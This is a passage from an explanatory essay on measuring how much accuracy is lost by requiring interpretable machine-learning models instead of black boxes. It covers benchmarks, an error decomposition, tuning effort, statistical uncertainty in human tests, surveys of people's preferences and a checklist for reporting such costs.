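| Metric | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Area under the ROC curve (how well the model ranks houses) | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Precision in the top 25% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Recall in the top 25% | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Precision is the share of the houses a model picks that sell above the threshold, and recall is the share of all houses selling above the threshold that the model picks. If only the interpretable models counted as legible, the cost would be about 1 point in accuracy, 7 points in precision and zero on the ranking measure. On the pupil data, the best models of each kind tied on precision.

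The 7-point gap should be interpreted with caution because it comes from XGBoost, a black-box model that no participant saw. Participants saw a random forest instead, which had the same precision as the tree (0.78), so there was no such gap between the models tested with people.

The gap may also overstate what assessors would gain. About a quarter of the houses sold above the threshold, so a list of exactly a quarter of all houses should have nearly equal precision and recall. The random forest's figures fit this (0.78 and 0.77), but XGBoost's don't (0.85 and 0.77). Bell and colleagues define precision over only those houses in the top quarter that the model also predicted to be above the threshold, so XGBoost's list was probably shorter than a quarter of all houses. Judging by recall, assessors who used their full quota might gain only about 3 points.

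The evidence on understanding is also limited. The question about the most important feature confused some participants because it was about the whole model but appeared with a single pupil or house. Each person answered only one question per task and model, and the questions for each problem drew on just four profiles. Each presentation had 69 to 91 users, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of 10 to 12 points. The study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. In the pupil data, the counts of absences and past failures included the year the models were predicting, which made the task easier for every model and may have narrowed the gap between them.

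### Does a trade-off exist?

Bell and colleagues were responding to the dispute over whether accuracy and legibility conflict. Some researchers, like Breiman, believe they do, while others, like Rudin, rarely find such a conflict in practice. Rudin wants people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

Her main argument, from the Rashomon effect, depends on how many good models there are. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 possible models is within a point of the best, and that 5,000 of the possible models are simple. If a simple model is as likely to be good as any other, and their chances are independent, about five simple models will be within a point of the best, and the chance that there are none is less than 1%. But if only 1 in a million models is that good, the chance that at least one simple model is that good is about 0.5%.

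The weak point is the assumption that simple models are as likely to be good as complex ones. That may be reasonable for predicting reoffending from a table of ten features, but it is much less reasonable for recognizing faces from pixels, where no short rule performs nearly as well as a complex model. Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computation.

Dziugaite and colleagues explain how both groups can be reporting their results correctly. They split a trained model's error into two parts. The *approximation error* is the lowest error that any model in the permitted set could achieve. The *estimation error* is the extra error from having to choose a model using limited data. Let $H$ be the full set of models and $H_I$ the legible ones, with approximation errors $R^*$ and estimation errors $E$. The measured cost of legibility is then

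$$\bigl[R^*(H_I) - R^*(H)\bigr] - \bigl[E(H) - E(H_I)\bigr]$$

As in the cost formula, the first bracket can't be negative. The second bracket is often positive, because a smaller set leaves less room to overfit. The theory gives an upper limit on the estimation error that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples.

Suppose that the best legible model is 2 points worse than the best model overall. With 1,000 examples, estimation error adds 6 points in the full set and 3 in the legible set. If both estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, the measured cost changes as follows:

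| Training examples | Estimation error, full set | Estimation error, legible set | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 4,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 16,000 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.7 |

A small hospital could honestly report that legibility improved its predictions, while a national health service with the same kind of patients reports that legibility made its predictions worse.

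The smaller, legible set can lose its advantage when the full set contains a nearly perfect model. Estimation error in the full set may then shrink in inverse proportion to the number of examples, which is much faster than in inverse proportion to the square root of that number. Estimation error in the legible set doesn't shrink as fast if every legible model still makes a fair number of mistakes. This fits Rudin's concession about vision and language.

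The analysis assumes that nobody uses the training data to decide which models are legible. A team that settles on a definition only after training its models and looking at the results can choose one that its favourite model meets, and the reported cost will be too low.

### What recent benchmarks can settle

Large comparisons of models on tables of data mostly support Rudin's side, though less strongly than their headlines suggest. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The cost can still be noticeable. If guessing scores 50% in the loan example and predictive power means improvement over guessing, a model with 90% of the ensemble's power is 87.8% accurate, which is 4.2 points below the ensemble.

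Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested an additive model on 300 data sets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at sorting cases into categories, although the researchers did not tune its settings. But the model has a surface for every pair of features as well as the usual curve for each feature, so with ten features a person would have to read 10 curves and 45 surfaces. The researchers show that some of the plots make sense, but they did not test whether people could use them to predict the model's outputs. The model would not count as human-understandable under many definitions in use, and its good ranking would then be no evidence about the cost of legibility.

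They also tested the model on cases unlike its training data by holding out a region of each of 22 data sets, and compared its loss of performance with that of LightGBM, a strong black box. The additive model's $R^2$, the share of variation that a model explains, fell by 0.247 less on average. Two data sets account for much of this average, and the median difference is about 0.12, but the additive model's $R^2$ fell less on 18 of the 22. A legible model that scores a point lower than a black box on familiar cases could therefore score no lower on unfamiliar ones, so the measured gap depends on the test data as well as the metric.

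Dimitriadis and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison on 20 data sets by Kruschel and colleagues, in which additive models were competitive with black boxes. Kruschel and colleagues judged interpretability by six properties of the models, such as sparsity and smoothness. Neither comparison measured what people could do with the models, so neither can show the cost under a human-grounded test.

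### Strong baselines and equal effort

The calculation compares the best model overall with the best one that passes, so tuning either model poorly distorts the result. If the lender spends a week tuning the ensemble but leaves the tree at its default settings, the tree might score only 86%, and the cost at the 80% pass mark would appear to be 6 points instead of 3. If the lender neglects the ensemble instead and it scores 90%, the additive model becomes the best overall at 91%, and the cost appears to be 2 points.

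Comparing black boxes with weak legible models can inflate the measured cost of legibility more than poor tuning does. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three models that it classes as fully interpretable with three black boxes, using a score that gives rare and common categories equal weight. On one data set, the best black box scored 0.638, logistic regression 0.224, a decision tree 0.448 and XNNTab, the paper's own neural network, 0.634. The cost is 41 points if logistic regression is the best legible model available, 19 points if the decision tree is, and less than half a point if XNNTab is. Anyone who doesn't accept that XNNTab is legible should report 19 points. On another data set, XNNTab was the best of the three interpretable models but scored 6 points below the best black box.

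*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its organizers keep up to date, shows how much tuning matters. It rates models on the Elo scale from chess, where the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Tuned LightGBM is rated 1450 and a tuned explainable boosting machine, a popular kind of additive model, is rated 1236, so by the usual Elo formula LightGBM should win about 77% of the time. It should win 87% of the time if it also combines several tuned versions of itself while the additive model keeps its default settings. Against a tuned linear model, tuned LightGBM should win 96% of the time. These win rates don't measure how large each win is, so they can't be converted into a cost in points. Combining several versions also improves the additive model, but the combination may be harder to read and would need its own test with people.

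Equal effort is hard to define. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* gave every model up to 50 attempts at finding good settings on each portion of the data, within 6,000 seconds on a single processor core. A linear model can finish all 50 attempts in that time, but a slow search for a formula may not. The study covers 16 interpretable models and 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and formula search were clearly the best at predicting quantities, but most models performed similarly at predicting categories. A weak legible baseline is therefore a bigger danger when predicting quantities, such as prices, than when predicting yes-or-no decisions. The study includes no black boxes, so it can't measure the cost of legibility, and the "interpretability tax" it reports is extra training time.

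Tuning can also change how legible a model is. A search that optimizes only for accuracy may make a tree deeper, which is why that study limited trees to a depth of 6. If the lender tunes the tree after testing it on people, the 82% score applies only to the old tree, and the lender has to test the new one.

### Scores near the pass mark

Scores from people are usually much less certain than accuracy scores from a computer. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked 50 people to pick a model's correct prediction from four options, using heatmaps of the image regions behind each one. When the model was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time on average, but individual scores had a standard deviation of 33.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average is about 62% to 81%, so the study could not establish whether the heatmaps meet a pass mark within that range.

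In the loan example, the tree's 82% is only 2 points above the pass mark. Suppose that 50 lay people took the test and their scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error is

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 2.8 \text{ points}$$

If errors are roughly normal and nothing else is known about the tree, there is about a 76% chance that its true score is at least 80%, in which case it passes and the cost is 3 points. Otherwise, with a probability of about 24%, only the rule list passes and the cost is 8 points. It is better to report both possible costs with their probabilities than their average of 4.2 points, because no pair of models in the example differs by that amount.

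Some measurers may prefer to pass a model only if the whole confidence interval is above the mark. With 50 people, the tree would fail this stricter rule and the cost would be 8 points. A score of 82% would need about 385 people to pass, because a larger sample narrows the interval. Under such a rule, small studies tend to report higher costs than large ones for the same models.

Testing many similar candidates creates the opposite problem. Suppose the lender tries ten versions of the tree, each with a true score of 78%, on separate groups of 50 people. Each version has a 24% chance of reaching 80% by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 94%. Retesting the winner on new people would expose most of these false passes.

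The difference in accuracy is uncertain too. Suppose that on 1,000 test cases, only the ensemble is right in 50 and only the tree is right in 20. The ensemble is then 3 percentage points more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4 to 4.6. The lender should also choose the best candidates on one set of cases and measure the cost on another, because a model's score on the cases used to select it is usually a little too high.

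### What people would give up for legibility

Surveys that ask how much performance people would be willing to lose for legibility sometimes get mistaken for measurements of the cost.

Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. The average answers were 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2% for medium-risk ones such as grocery checkouts, and 10.9% for high-risk ones such as self-driving cars. Participants wanted these explanations even though they were not very useful. Those who saw an explanation still believed the model's wrong predictions 54% to 67% of the time.

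In *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, Pan, Wang and Hara (2020) asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a readable rule and a black box for individual predictions, showing them the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% chose the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms. At a loss of 5%, that share fell by about another 20 percentage points. At least 30% chose the rule even at a loss of 25%, so the average loss people would accept describes few of them well.

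In the loan example, the tree is 3.3% less accurate than the ensemble in relative terms, which most of Pan and colleagues' participants would probably accept. The rule list is 8.7% less accurate, which far fewer would accept. These preferences can help the lender decide whether a requirement is worthwhile, but they don't change the loss in accuracy, which is 3 percentage points for the tree and 8 for the rule list.

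Survey results also differ on the effect of higher stakes. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in total. Participants considered interpretability important, especially when a decision had serious consequences. But when they placed a slider between a fully accurate AI that nobody could explain and a fully explainable one with no accuracy, they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high. In *HIVE*, higher stakes made people demand more accuracy before they would give up explanations.

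The wording may explain much of the disagreement. The slider asked people to trade accuracy against explanations in the abstract, and Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may have made it more attractive. Participants in *HIVE* had just spent several minutes using explanations and were judging an alternative without them. Stakes also had very little effect on slider responses when each person saw only one level of stakes. No one in either survey was choosing a system that would make real decisions about them, so a regulator should be cautious about using either survey to set an acceptable cost.

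### What a report must state

A reader can interpret or recalculate a legibility cost only if the report states:

- every candidate model, including the black boxes, with its accuracy and how much tuning it received
- the performance metric and the test data, with results on other metrics that users care about
- the definition of legibility, and for a proxy, any evidence that it predicts what people can do
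- what evaluators saw of each model, since a different diagram or a warning can change the result
- the test itself, including how the measurer chose the questions and what someone would score by guessing or by knowing only the right answers
- who the evaluators were, how many took part, what they already knew and whom the measurer excluded
- how long they had to learn the model and to answer each question, and what happened to late answers
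- the pass mark, when and why the measurer chose it, and the cost at nearby marks (the 20-point legibility tax, for example, depends on requiring that people judge solutions as well as they judged the initial model's)
- the best model overall and the best one that passed, by name, with the uncertainty in their accuracy and legibility scores
- any requirement that no candidate met, reported as undefined and not as zero or as a very high cost
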